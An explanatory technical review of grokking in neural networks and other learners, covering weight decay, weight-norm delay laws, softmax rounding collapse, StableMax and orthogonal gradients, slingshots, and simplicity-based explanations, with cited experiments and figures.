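Xu and colleagues guarantee a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ once the number of examples $n$ is large enough compared with $b^4\|\theta^*\|^4/\varepsilon^2$. The largest possible squared answer is $b^2\|\theta^*\|^2$, and guaranteeing a test error of a hundredth of that value requires 100 times as many examples as guaranteeing a tenth. The condition doesn't depend on the number of features, so a model with far more weights than examples can still generalise if the true weights are small.

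### Slow directions and weak signals

A slow speed can also arise without weight decay. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai, 2023) analyses linear regression without it, on Gaussian data with about as many features as examples. In that setting, the training set constrains some directions only very weakly.

If the features are independent with variance 1 and there are $\gamma$ features per example, with $\gamma$ below 1, a standard result on random matrices gives the variance of the training examples along the slowest direction, $\mu$, as about $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$. This is 0.086 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.0026 at 0.9 and 0.000025 at 0.99, so the slowest direction takes over 3,000 times as long to learn at 0.99 as at 0.5. Errors in that direction barely raise the training loss, because the training examples hardly vary along it. New examples vary as much along it as along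 any other direction, so the same errors raise the test loss much more.

In linear models too, the sudden rise in accuracy can come from how predictions are scored. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Levi and colleagues showed that accuracy can jump without the model discovering a new representation. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect in ridge regression. The test loss fell smoothly, but accuracy plateaued and then rose late when they counted a prediction as correct only if it was within a fixed distance of the true answer.

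*Statistical Vignettes*, from October 2026, gives formulas for the delay in a model with one useful feature and many useless ones. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, a core feature equal to the label times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ nuisance features that are pure noise. The core feature determines the label however small $\varepsilon$ is, but the model is slow to use it when $\varepsilon$ is small. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each nuisance feature by a single weight.

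With nearly as many nuisance features as examples, the model can fit most of the training labels by exploiting chance patterns in the noise. This happens quickly. Meanwhile $q = \varepsilon uv$, the core feature's contribution to the correct answer, grows slowly from a small starting value $q_0$ towards 1. Without weight decay, the time until the model reaches a chosen test accuracy is about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{(1-q_0)\,q_1}{q_0\,(1-q_1)}$$

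where $\gamma = d/n$ and $q_1$ is the value of $q$ needed for that accuracy. With 400 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $q_0 = 0.01$ and a target of 95%, the formula gives about 510 units of training time for 200 nuisance features and 3,100 for 360. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the delay, whereas a tenfold cut in $q_0$ adds only 1,150 units to the longer one.

Close to the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough nuisance features to fit any labels, learning the core feature is not enough for high test accuracy. Test accuracy depends on $q$ divided by the norm of the nuisance weights, which is roughly $(1-q)\sqrt{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$. With 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, a model with $q = 0.9$ gets only about 84% of new examples right. With 200 nuisance features, the same $q$ gives almost perfect accuracy. Near the threshold, the model therefore needs another long period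 of training to remove the remaining noise.

Data far from any such threshold can also produce a delay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier, trained without weight decay, that separates two classes with a clear gap between them. The classifier has weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and the best boundary has $b = 0$. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss. If one class has more of these examples than the other, the imbalance pushes $b$ away from zero.

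The offset $b$ eventually settles at a fixed value, while the weight norm $\|w\|$ keeps growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The boundary's distance from the right place is $|b|/\|w\|$, so it shrinks slowly. Halving it requires doubling the logarithm, for example by going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

### What gets simpler when there is no rule to find?

In ridge regression, the features are fixed before training, so there is no circuit to build or algorithm to discover. The weight norm falls, and in a sense the description of the weights also gets shorter. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, specifying the early weights takes 1,000 numbers, most of them left over from the random start. The final weights are a combination of the 100 training examples' features, so given those examples, 100 numbers are enough to specify them.

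The delay is the time training takes to erase the random initial weights. Xu and colleagues note that the solution training eventually reaches is the one it would reach from zero weights without weight decay. Starting from zero would therefore remove the delay.

In their main experiment, a model can count as generalising without learning the true weights. The threshold is a test loss below 0.01, and a model that predicted zero for every input would have a loss of about 0.001, so the model only has to forget its starting weights. The theorem also covers harder cases, in which the model has to learn something about $\theta^*$, but in this experiment a late fall in test loss need not mean that it has.

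The core-feature model becomes simpler in a different way, going from hundreds of features to relying on one when there are 360 nuisance features. Its weight norm grows, though, because a core feature with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs $uv = 100$. In the example above, the squared norm rises from about 11 after the early fit to 200 at the end. Weight decay opposes this change, and a strength of 0.001 is enough to prevent it. In the classifier of Vedantam and colleagues, the norm grows without limit while the number of weights in use stays the same.

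A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that a network is moving towards a rule, because it requires only that errors on new examples disappear more slowly than errors on the training set. For modular addition, the evidence for a rule comes from examining the internals of trained networks, not from their learning curves.

### Waiting for the norm to fall

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* applies the idea of a slow, steady shrinkage to real networks. If weight decay reduces the squared norm by a constant fraction $r$ per step, the time needed to go from its value at memorisation, $V_{\text{mem}}$, to its value in the generalising solution, $V_{\text{gen}}$, is

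$$T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{gen}}}$$

The paper derives this law, up to a constant factor, for networks that behave almost linearly after they have memorised. It tests the law in 293 runs, mostly with one-layer transformers trained on half of an addition table. With a modulus of 53, the squared norm of the weights fell from 5,366 to 188. A learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 shrink the weights by 0.1% per step and the squared norm by 0.2%, so the predicted delay is $\ln(5{,}366/188)/0.002$, or about 1,680 steps. The measured delay was 2,086 steps.

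| Modulus | Step at which the network fits the training set | Step at which it generalises | Delay | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 250 | 2,336 | 2,086 | 1,679 |
| 97 | 736 | 1,686 | 950 | 1,322 |
| 127 | 1,086 | 1,671 | 585 | 1,004 |

Across 49 runs with seven moduli, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The law correctly predicts the order of magnitude and the trend, but it underestimates how much the delay changes with the modulus. Between the smallest and largest moduli, the measured delay fell by 72% and the predicted one by 40%.

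Other comparisons fit the law less well. When the task changed from addition to multiplication modulo 97, the delay became 3.5 times as long, but the logarithm of the norm ratio rose by only about a fifth. The law also implies that a tenfold cut in the learning rate should lengthen training about tenfold, but going from 0.001 to 0.0001 lengthened it 57-fold. In ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the predicted and measured delays were almost uncorrelated, although the delays were recorded only in multiples of 200 steps.

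The law is still useful as a rough guide to how long to keep training. The paper estimates the rate and the final norm from the first 100 steps after memorisation, then uses them to predict the delay. Over 60 runs, the average error was 35%. The prediction was too long in 57 of them, so a researcher who relied on it would seldom have stopped training too early.

The law also requires an optimiser that lets the network memorise the training data despite weight decay. The transformers used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate and weight decay, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had learned anything.

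### Holding the norm still

If a network generalises when its norm has fallen far enough, a network whose norm can't fall should never generalise. The same group tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 59, without constraining its norm, and found that the norm was about 54.6 when the network generalised. They then trained identical copies and, from some point after memorisation, rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, where the corresponding norm was about 37.

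| Held norm, as a multiple of the norm at which free networks generalised | Median steps to generalise, no attention | Median steps to generalise, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

Clamped networks generalised at whatever norm the team chose, so a network doesn't have to reach any particular one of these norms to generalise. But higher norms made them much slower. In the network without attention, the time grew like $e^{7.6\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the multiple in the first column, so each increase of 0.1 in $\rho$ roughly doubled it. In the transformer, the exponent was about twice as large. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened training only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

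At a multiple of 1.30, no network generalised within 20,000 steps, which the group had earlier taken to mean that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, most of them generalised.

The clamp itself doesn't seem to cause the delay, because holding the norm at its natural value barely changed the timing. Rescaling the norm once had little effect, since training soon restored its usual value. When the norm was held below its natural value, the speed-up was no different from that of stronger weight decay, so only the slowdown at high norms is clearly an effect of the norm itself.

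The result shows that these networks differ from ridge regression. In a linear model, the training data fix the constrained part of the weights, so a high total norm requires a large free part, and the model can't generalise while the norm stays high. The clamped networks did generalise, so they must have reorganised their weights without reducing the total norm. They may have moved weight from memorised answers to the general rule, as the theory of circuit efficiency would allow, but the experiment did not examine the networks' internals.

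The paper doesn't derive the exponential. It may arise because larger weights produce more confident answers, which leaves less training loss to drive further change. AdamW should cancel some of this effect, though, because it takes relatively larger steps when gradients are small.

The exponential also holds only over a limited range. In the network without attention, it fitted the data up to a multiple of 1.25, but at 1.30 the delay was about 30% shorter than predicted. No one has tested much higher norms, so there could be a level at which networks never generalise. There seems to be a lower limit too, since at a multiple of 0.85, networks learning addition modulo 31 did not generalise in the time allowed.

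The law did not hold in a transformer with layer normalisation, because layer normalisation stops the size of most weights from determining the size of the outputs. Holding any single group of weights above its usual norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. On sparse parity, clamping the norm at a high value had the same effect as weak weight decay, so there was no separate slowdown.

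### Depth, architecture and activation

Published delays for the same task vary widely, partly because research groups use different networks and settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) varied these factors on addition modulo 97, with 20% of the table used for training and three to five runs per setting.

Weight decay had the clearest effect. In a four-layer network trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, the average delay was 220,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.0001, 45,333 at 0.0005 and 25,333 at 0.001. Multiplying each delay by its weight decay gives 22, 23 and 25, so the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay, as the linear theory predicts. At 0.002, the network could no longer memorise the training set. Transformers trained with AdamW did not show this relationship. Their delay was about 35,000 steps at a weight decay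 of 0.5, 65,000 at 2 and 24,000 at 5.

The results for depth are harder to interpret. Four of five two-layer networks generalised, none of the four-layer ones did, and three of five eight-layer ones did. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and had layer normalisation and shortcut connections between layers. Manir and Rupa first suggest that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorising solution, but their results list no step at which these networks memorised, and they later attribute the failure to weight decay too strong to allow memorisation. Four-layer networks with twice the width, weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate generalised in all five runs, so the original failure was due more to the settings than to depth.

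The delay was 1.9 times as long for transformers as for networks without attention when each had its best weight decay. This gap is well within the noise. The delay for transformers averaged 50,800 steps with a standard deviation of 38,745, and the same transformer setting had averaged 24,000 steps in an earlier set of three runs.

The choice of activation function, which turns each neuron's total into its output, made a larger difference. With the same weight decay, networks took about four times as long to generalise with ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, as with GELU, a smoother alternative. In single runs where the norm was also recorded, the ReLU network took 180,000 steps and the GELU network took 54,000, although both started at the same norm and generalised at nearly the same one. If weight decay alone determined the delay, the two should have taken about equally long,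 so the speed at which a network builds the general solution must also matter.

### More data and larger networks

Power and colleagues found that networks generalise sooner with more training data. The delay also shrinks because memorising more data takes longer. Each network in the table of moduli above trained on half of its addition table, so raising the modulus from 53 to 127 increased the training set from about 1,400 pairs to about 8,000. The delay fell by 1,501 steps, because memorisation came 836 steps later and generalisation came 665 steps earlier. The comparison is imperfect because a larger modulus also changes the task.

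Network size affects memorisation even more strongly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* estimated that its transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, by measuring how many random answers they could learn. The time they needed to memorise then depended on the fraction $f$ of this capacity that the training answers would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\,e^{11.1 f}\ \text{epochs}$$

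Half of the table for division modulo 113 gives 6,328 training answers, which take about 43,300 bits to store. They would fill 28% of the capacity of a network with 200,000 parameters, which would take about 260 epochs to memorise them. They would fill 5.5% of the capacity of a network with a million parameters, which would take 22 epochs. Generalisation also got faster as networks grew, but by much less, which is why the larger ones grokked. The formula was fitted to measurements, and the paper tested it only for values of $f$ between about 0.02 and 0.51.

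The delay becomes less consistent as the dataset grows. After fitting similar formulas to moduli up to 139, the paper predicted that no network size would consistently show a delay at moduli above about 168. Tests at moduli of 197 and 199 supported this, as none of the network sizes tried had a delay in all ten runs, though some individual runs may still have grokked. At a modulus of 199, half of the division table contains 19,701 examples.

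## Can grokking happen without weight decay or a falling weight norm?

Networks can grok without weight decay, and some do so while their weight norm rises. Power and colleagues' main example, a network trained on division, used no weight decay. The most detailed version of the simplification proposal, circuit efficiency, relies on weight decay to move a network from memorised answers to the rule, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. If networks make the same move without weight decay, either something else in training favours simpler solutions or simplicity isn't the reason for the move.

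### Networks whose norm rises

Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a deliberately simple setup without weight decay. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using squared error and ordinary gradient descent. Test accuracy rose late, and the weight norm grew during training. They saw the same curves with other moduli from 13 to 31.

This run is small, though, with only 53 pairs for testing, and about 86% of these should appear in the training set in reverse order. A network that had learned only that order doesn't matter could therefore get most of them right. Late success here is weaker evidence that the network learned a rule than late success after training on 30% of a larger table.

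In Singh and colleagues' transfer experiments, the norm also rose without weight decay for both addition and subtraction, but the networks were trained with a teacher that had already grokked. When the team removed the teacher and trained on 30% of the table, only the networks with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps.

Other results suggest that weight decay matters. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues saw no improvement on held-out examples without regularisation when the training set was small enough to produce a long delay. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports a similar failure on data from a standard physics model of interacting magnets. The network's layers became sparser as it grokked with weight decay, but without weight decay and with ordinary starting weights, the sparsity never changed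 and the network did not grok.

An explanation therefore has to cover both the networks that grok without weight decay and the many that don't.

### A larger norm can hide a more efficient solution

Gradient descent has an implicit bias towards large margins, and this bias can partly replace weight decay. The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead on any training example. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier can separate its training classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin for a given norm. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to networks in which scaling all the weights by $c$ scales the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is usually the number of layers.

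Maximising the margin for a given norm is equivalent to minimising the norm for a given margin, which is very close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Efficiency in this sense can improve while the total norm grows. Suppose a three-layer network has a norm of 40 and a margin of 8 after memorising, and later has a norm of 60 and a margin of 54. Multiplying the early weights by 1.5 would also give a norm of 60, but a margin of only $8 \times 1.5^3 = 27$. The later solution is more efficient despite its larger norm, because it could be scaled down to a norm of about 32 and still produce the early margin of 8.

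A rising norm is therefore not enough to refute the efficiency theory, which compares solutions that produce equally large logits. Kumar and colleagues trained networks with squared error, which fixes how large the outputs should be, and found that the generalising solution had a larger norm than the earlier one. This is not enough to refute the theory either, because the earlier solution to their polynomial task fitted the training data imperfectly, and memorising the data perfectly might have required an even larger norm.

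The bias towards large margins acts slowly. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) summarise the theory for linear classifiers in *The Slingshot Mechanism*. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, while the margin improves at a rate of only $1/\log t$. The boundary in Vedantam and colleagues' linear classifier moved into place just as slowly. Such slow progress could produce a very long delay if the solution with the largest margin is also the one that generalises, but it may not be. The theorems also don't cover squared error, so they can't explain Kumar and colleagues' run.

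### When rounding stops learning

In practice, the slow improvement can stop because computers store numbers with limited precision. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers, where the right one has a logit of 9 and the others have logits of −9. The loss should be

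$$\ln(1 + 2e^{-18}) \approx 0.00000003$$

In single precision, the usual format for these experiments, adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is therefore zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero because the computer never adds them to 1.

Whether collapse occurs depends on the odds in favour of the right answer. Barron and colleagues give the following limits in terms of the natural logarithm of these odds.

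| Number format | Limit on the log odds | Probability left for wrong answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | about 1 in 250 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | about 1 in 16 million |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵ |

Once a network gets every training example right, it can reach the limit just by scaling up its logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. Many networks can do it by enlarging all their weights in proportion. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, after the networks had memorised the training set, the updates lined up closely with this direction, especially in the last layer, where the cosine similarity reached 0.9 (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

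This suggests that generalisation is delayed because most of each update makes the network more confident in answers it already gives, and only a small part changes how it computes them. If collapse comes before enough of these small changes have accumulated, the network never generalises.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without regularisation. When they trained on 60% or 70% of the addition table, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. Collapse came later in double precision than in single precision, which allowed test accuracy to rise further. With 40% of the table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. The team also set the gradients for the right answers to zero, which stopped generalisation in much the same way.

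The result helps explain the failures without weight decay, but single-precision rounding can't fully explain them. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's team already used double precision to reduce such errors. Double precision only raises the limit from 16.6 to 36.7, and it did not get Prieto and colleagues' networks to generalise from 40% of the table either.

### Two ways to keep learning

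The first remedy in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* is StableMax, which replaces the exponential in softmax with

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

StableMax gives a right answer with a logit of 99 a value of 100 and a wrong one with a logit of −99 a value of 0.01, a ratio of 10,000. With exponentials the ratio would be $e^{198}$. Larger logits therefore reduce the loss much more slowly under StableMax, and rounding errors are much less likely. The same networks, trained on 40% of the table, grokked without any regularisation while their weight norm increased substantially.

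This is probably the best example of grokking with a rising norm, because the networks learned from bare answers on a standard task where they had previously failed. Rounding may not have been the only obstacle, since StableMax also changes the loss that training minimises. StableMax is also not always enough. Singh and colleagues used it, but their networks without a teacher or weight decay still failed when trained on 30% of the table. Those networks had less data than Prieto and colleagues' networks, and perhaps too few training steps.

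Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test by rearranging the ordinary loss so that the computer never adds a very small number to 1. This removes the rounding error without changing what the network is trained to do. On $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97, without weight decay, a network with the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy, then dropped to 23% when it hit the single-precision limit at about step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, the same kind of network continued to 85%. Rounding error therefore lowered test accuracy, but removing it did not bring accuracy to 100%.

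The second remedy removes naïve loss minimisation itself. ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad") uses only the part of the gradient $g$ that is perpendicular to the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(g - \frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta\right)$$

With this rule, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no initial period of overfitting. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step perpendicular to the weights adds its own squared length to their squared norm, so the norm couldn't fall during this run. Since there was no delay, the run isn't an example of grokking, but it shows that a network can generalise without its norm ever decreasing. It also supports the explanation for the delay, because the delay disappeared when the team removed the part of the update thought to cause it.

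Weight decay has a similar but less direct effect. It pulls the weights in the opposite direction to naïve loss minimisation, and once the two balance, only updates in other directions can make further progress. On this account, weight decay matters because it keeps training going, whether or not the final solution has a small norm.

Squared error avoids the problem in a different way, by penalising outputs that overshoot their targets, so making the logits ever larger doesn't help. Prieto and colleagues think this is why shallow networks trained with squared error, such as those of Kumar and colleagues, can grok without regularisation. In the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise, which the argument about logits doesn't explain.

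How easily a network can memorise also matters. Prieto and colleagues replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, which made the training pairs harder to tell apart. Training and test accuracy then rose together, again without regularisation.

A later study of ⊥Grad adds little. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2026) reports that when the method was switched on at a random point between epochs 5,000 and 20,000, grokking followed 39 to 77 epochs later on average. Applying it from epoch 50 in shorter runs did not produce grokking, which is hard to reconcile with the original result. However, the paper describes the method as adding large constants to the loss. A constant has no effect on the gradient, so this can't be the rule above. The study also used 100,000 pairs for addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769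 distinct pairs. If the training and test sets were sampled from those, nearly every test pair would also have been in the training set.

### Slingshots

Before anyone had linked grokking to rounding errors, Thilak and colleagues repeated the division experiment without weight decay, using Adam instead of AdamW. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. Between those points, the norm of the last layer's weights repeatedly grew rapidly, then stopped growing as the training loss spiked. They called each cycle a slingshot.

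The network's internal features hardly changed while the norm was growing but changed quickly around the spikes, and test accuracy often jumped at the same time. Without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost only at the start of a slingshot. In the experiments, slingshots occurred with Adam and similar optimisers on many kinds of network, but never with ordinary gradient descent.

The spikes depend on how Adam sets its step size. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

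$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{\text{average gradient}}{\text{typical size of the gradient} + \epsilon}$$

When $\epsilon$ was larger, there were fewer slingshots and grokking came later. At the largest value, $10^{-5}$, there were none, and the network showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 steps.

Thilak and colleagues suspected that the weights were moving into regions where the loss curves too sharply for such large steps, but they had no satisfactory theory. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces the spikes to rounding. Calculating only the loss in double precision removes them. According to Barron and colleagues, once every example in a batch has passed the rounding limit, the gradients almost vanish, and Adam's estimate of their usual size shrinks towards zero. When a few examples then slip back below the limit, their gradients return at once, and Adam divides them by that tiny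 estimate and takes an enormous step.

Slingshots probably don't cause grokking in general. Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked with ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't produce slingshots. The experiment with $\epsilon$ is also ambiguous. Adam's steps shrink once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, so a large $\epsilon$ slows all late learning as well as preventing slingshots. In Barron and colleagues' runs, slingshots did harm. The drop from 61% to 23% was a slingshot, and on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, final test accuracy averaged 94% with slingshots and 100% without.

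Slingshots might still help networks that would otherwise stop learning. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots prevent complete softmax collapse, which would explain why they accompany grokking without weight decay. Thilak and colleagues themselves found that weight decay gave comparable test accuracy much sooner and without the instability. They concluded that keeping the weights from growing uncontrollably might matter most.

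### How large a step is, relative to the weights

Uncontrolled growth can slow learning even without rounding errors. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling the weights may leave every output unchanged. The gradient is then half as large, and a step half as long on weights twice the size makes only a quarter of the relative change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* uses the effective learning rate to measure this. For a network whose outputs don't depend on the scale of its weights, it is

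$$\frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{ for Adam}$$

A falling norm raises the effective learning rate, and so does a larger $\eta$. If grokking depends on the effective rate, a network should be able to grok at a constant norm. The team tested this with a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 117 from 20% of the table. They let the norm change freely in one set of runs, and in another they periodically rescaled the weights to keep it roughly constant.

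The networks with a constant norm generalised quickly and consistently, while those with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do so. The networks in the previous section's norm-clamping experiment could also generalise at a fixed norm. In further runs, the team trained a network for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised the rate. Raising it to 0.01 changed the network's features and led to grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did neither.

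A high effective rate wasn't always enough. After the team added layer normalisation, the networks with a constant norm failed to generalise at all. Layer normalisation had made the inputs to the attention mechanism so large that attention became hard to train. The team solved this by applying weight decay only to the scaling factors inside the normalisation layers. In that architecture, some weights had to shrink, but the total norm didn't.

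This account overlaps with that of Prieto and colleagues. Growth along the direction of the weights doesn't improve the model's answers, and it makes every later step smaller relative to the weights. ⊥Grad prevents most of that growth, so its success fits both explanations.

### Penalties on something other than the norm

The cases so far show that a small norm isn't necessary. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* describes tasks where minimising the ordinary norm leads to the wrong solution. One task is to fit a linear model with 100 weights to 30 training examples, where only five of the true weights are nonzero. Training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as the $\ell_1$ norm.

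The $\ell_1$ penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount at each step, whereas weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Suppose two weights start at 1 and 0.01, and the rate is one millionth per step. After 10,000 steps, the $\ell_1$ penalty has reduced them to 0.99 and 0, removing the small weight completely, while weight decay has reduced them to 0.99 and 0.0099.

In the experiment, the training error became very small early on, but the $\ell_1$ penalty brought the model to the five true weights only much later. With weight decay and large starting weights, the test error also dropped abruptly after a delay, but the model never recovered the true weights. The paper calls this "grokking without understanding". In a similar experiment with a 10-by-10 table of rank 2, recovery also came late when the penalty favoured low rank.

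The earlier model, trained only on the input (2, 1, 1) with answer 2, shows why the ordinary norm is misleading here. The table compares its two perfect fits.

| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Ordinary norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the true rule is to copy the first number, moving to that rule lowers one norm and raises the other. Both sets of weights give exactly the same answer on the training example, so they do not differ in confidence.

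The paper also proves that, for a wide class of penalties, the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\beta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The proof assumes that the penalty is weak and favours a solution that generalises. For ordinary weight decay, this scaling agrees with the linear theory in the previous section.

The effect also occurs outside linear models. In a network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, penalties favouring sparsity or low rank produced grokking, as weight decay did, and the ordinary weight norm grew under the sparsity penalty. Since a sparsity penalty failed to produce grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformers, the right penalty seems to depend on the network as well as the task.

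In the sparse task, gradient descent finds the sparse solution without an explicit $\ell_1$ penalty if each weight is a product of several factors that all start small. This structure has the same effect as the penalty. Each factor changes at a speed that depends on the size of the others, so weights that have begun to grow pull further ahead of those that haven't.

### Which kind of simplicity?

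These results show that a falling weight norm can't be the general explanation for grokking. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that training moves to a solution that is simpler in some sense. In the sparse task, the final solution uses five weights instead of 100. In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, the neurons' weights initially pointed in all directions, then lined up with a single direction as the norm rose.

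No experiment could disprove the weaker claim if any property that happens to improve can count as simplicity. The guarantees based on description length required the measure to be fixed before seeing the data, and a test of this claim should also fix its measure of simplicity in advance. Sparsity and low rank meet this condition in the experiments above because the researchers built them into the task, but for the same reason those experiments can't show what kind of simplicity training favours elsewhere.

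*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports low effective rank in networks that generalise without weight decay, which is the most relevant measurement of such networks so far. But those networks trained on 90% of the data, and with that much data generalisation is usually not delayed by much.

Other candidate measures come from Satvik Golechha's 2024 work on grokking in real-world tasks. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Golechha suggested that a sharp fall in weight entropy, a measure of how widely the weights' sizes are spread, signals generalisation. Golechha also reported that the sparsity of the neurons' activity plateaus before grokking. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* tracks both quantities alongside the weight norm in runs without weight decay.

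DeMoss and colleagues' compression experiments don't show whether grokking without weight decay is also a move to a simpler solution, because their networks without regularisation never generalised. Networks trained with StableMax would be a better test, since they grok without weight decay and their weight norm rises. If the compressed size or effective rank of these networks fell as they generalised, the simplification proposal would no longer depend on weight decay. If neither fell, it would be much harder to argue that grokking in these networks is a simplification.

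## Does grokking happen beyond small networks trained on arithmetic?

Grokking occurs in some models that are not neural networks, and in transformers over a hundred times as large as the one in the original experiment. The evidence is weaker for models trained on photographs or ordinary text. These models often improve at something late in training, but usually not in accuracy on ordinary held-out examples. When that accuracy does improve late, the delay is short or depends on how researchers grouped the examples.

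### Learners that are not neural networks

A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training inputs. A simple version has two settings: a length scale, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and an amplitude, which sets how widely the predictions can vary. With a very short length scale, the process can pass through every training point and still predict almost nothing useful between them.

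In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) tuned a model's two settings to reduce the sum of an error term and a complexity term. With only two settings, they could map how both terms varied and plot the path of training on that map. The task was to fit a sine wave, so grokking here means a late fall in held-out error rather than a late rise in accuracy.

| Starting point | Error on training data | Complexity | Grokking |
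|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | low | no |
| B | low | high | yes |
| C | low | low | no |

Training from point A showed no delay in generalisation because it could reach a simple solution with low error more easily than a complicated one. At point B, the process already fitted the data, and the complexity term then slowly moved it to a simpler fit.

Miller and colleagues propose that this is a general route to grokking. It requires that complicated solutions with low error are easy to reach in training, that simple ones are harder to reach, and that a path on which the total loss never rises connects the two. A penalty on complexity then moves the learner along the path. They also assume that simpler solutions generalise better on the task. They state the simplification proposal in its most general form, without referring to circuits, features or even weights.

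They found the same pattern in linear regression, though only in a very specific set-up. The model had to classify a number $x$ as positive or negative from $x$ itself and three distracting inputs, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $\sin(100x)$. It had two training examples and started with a weight of 0.0005 on $x$ and 0.9 on each distracting input. Held-out accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and had caught up by about epoch 2,000, although it did not reach 100% in every run. Because the model has four weights and only two examples, it closely resembles the ridge regression in the section on delays, where weight decay slowly erases starting weights that the data don't determine. The model didn't grok without weight decay. The example shows that grokking can happen this way, but the researchers had to choose the starting weights to make it visible.

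Miller and colleagues found that Gaussian processes used for classification also generalised late, and didn't generalise at all once the complexity term was removed. But the evidence that complexity fell is poor in this case, because the complexity term measures distance from a reference model whose settings also change during training. As they acknowledge, values from two points in training are therefore not necessarily comparable.

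### Hiding the task among useless inputs

Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay by changing only the data. They took six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 and added 10 to 40 random binary digits, which had no bearing on the answer, to every input. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained with weight decay, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added digits.

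The added digits work like a serial number on each training example. A network can use them to memorise answers, and each extra digit gives it more ways to do so. The general rule has to ignore the digits, so adding more doesn't create new ways to express it. If the proposed mechanism is right, this makes complicated solutions easier to reach than simple ones.

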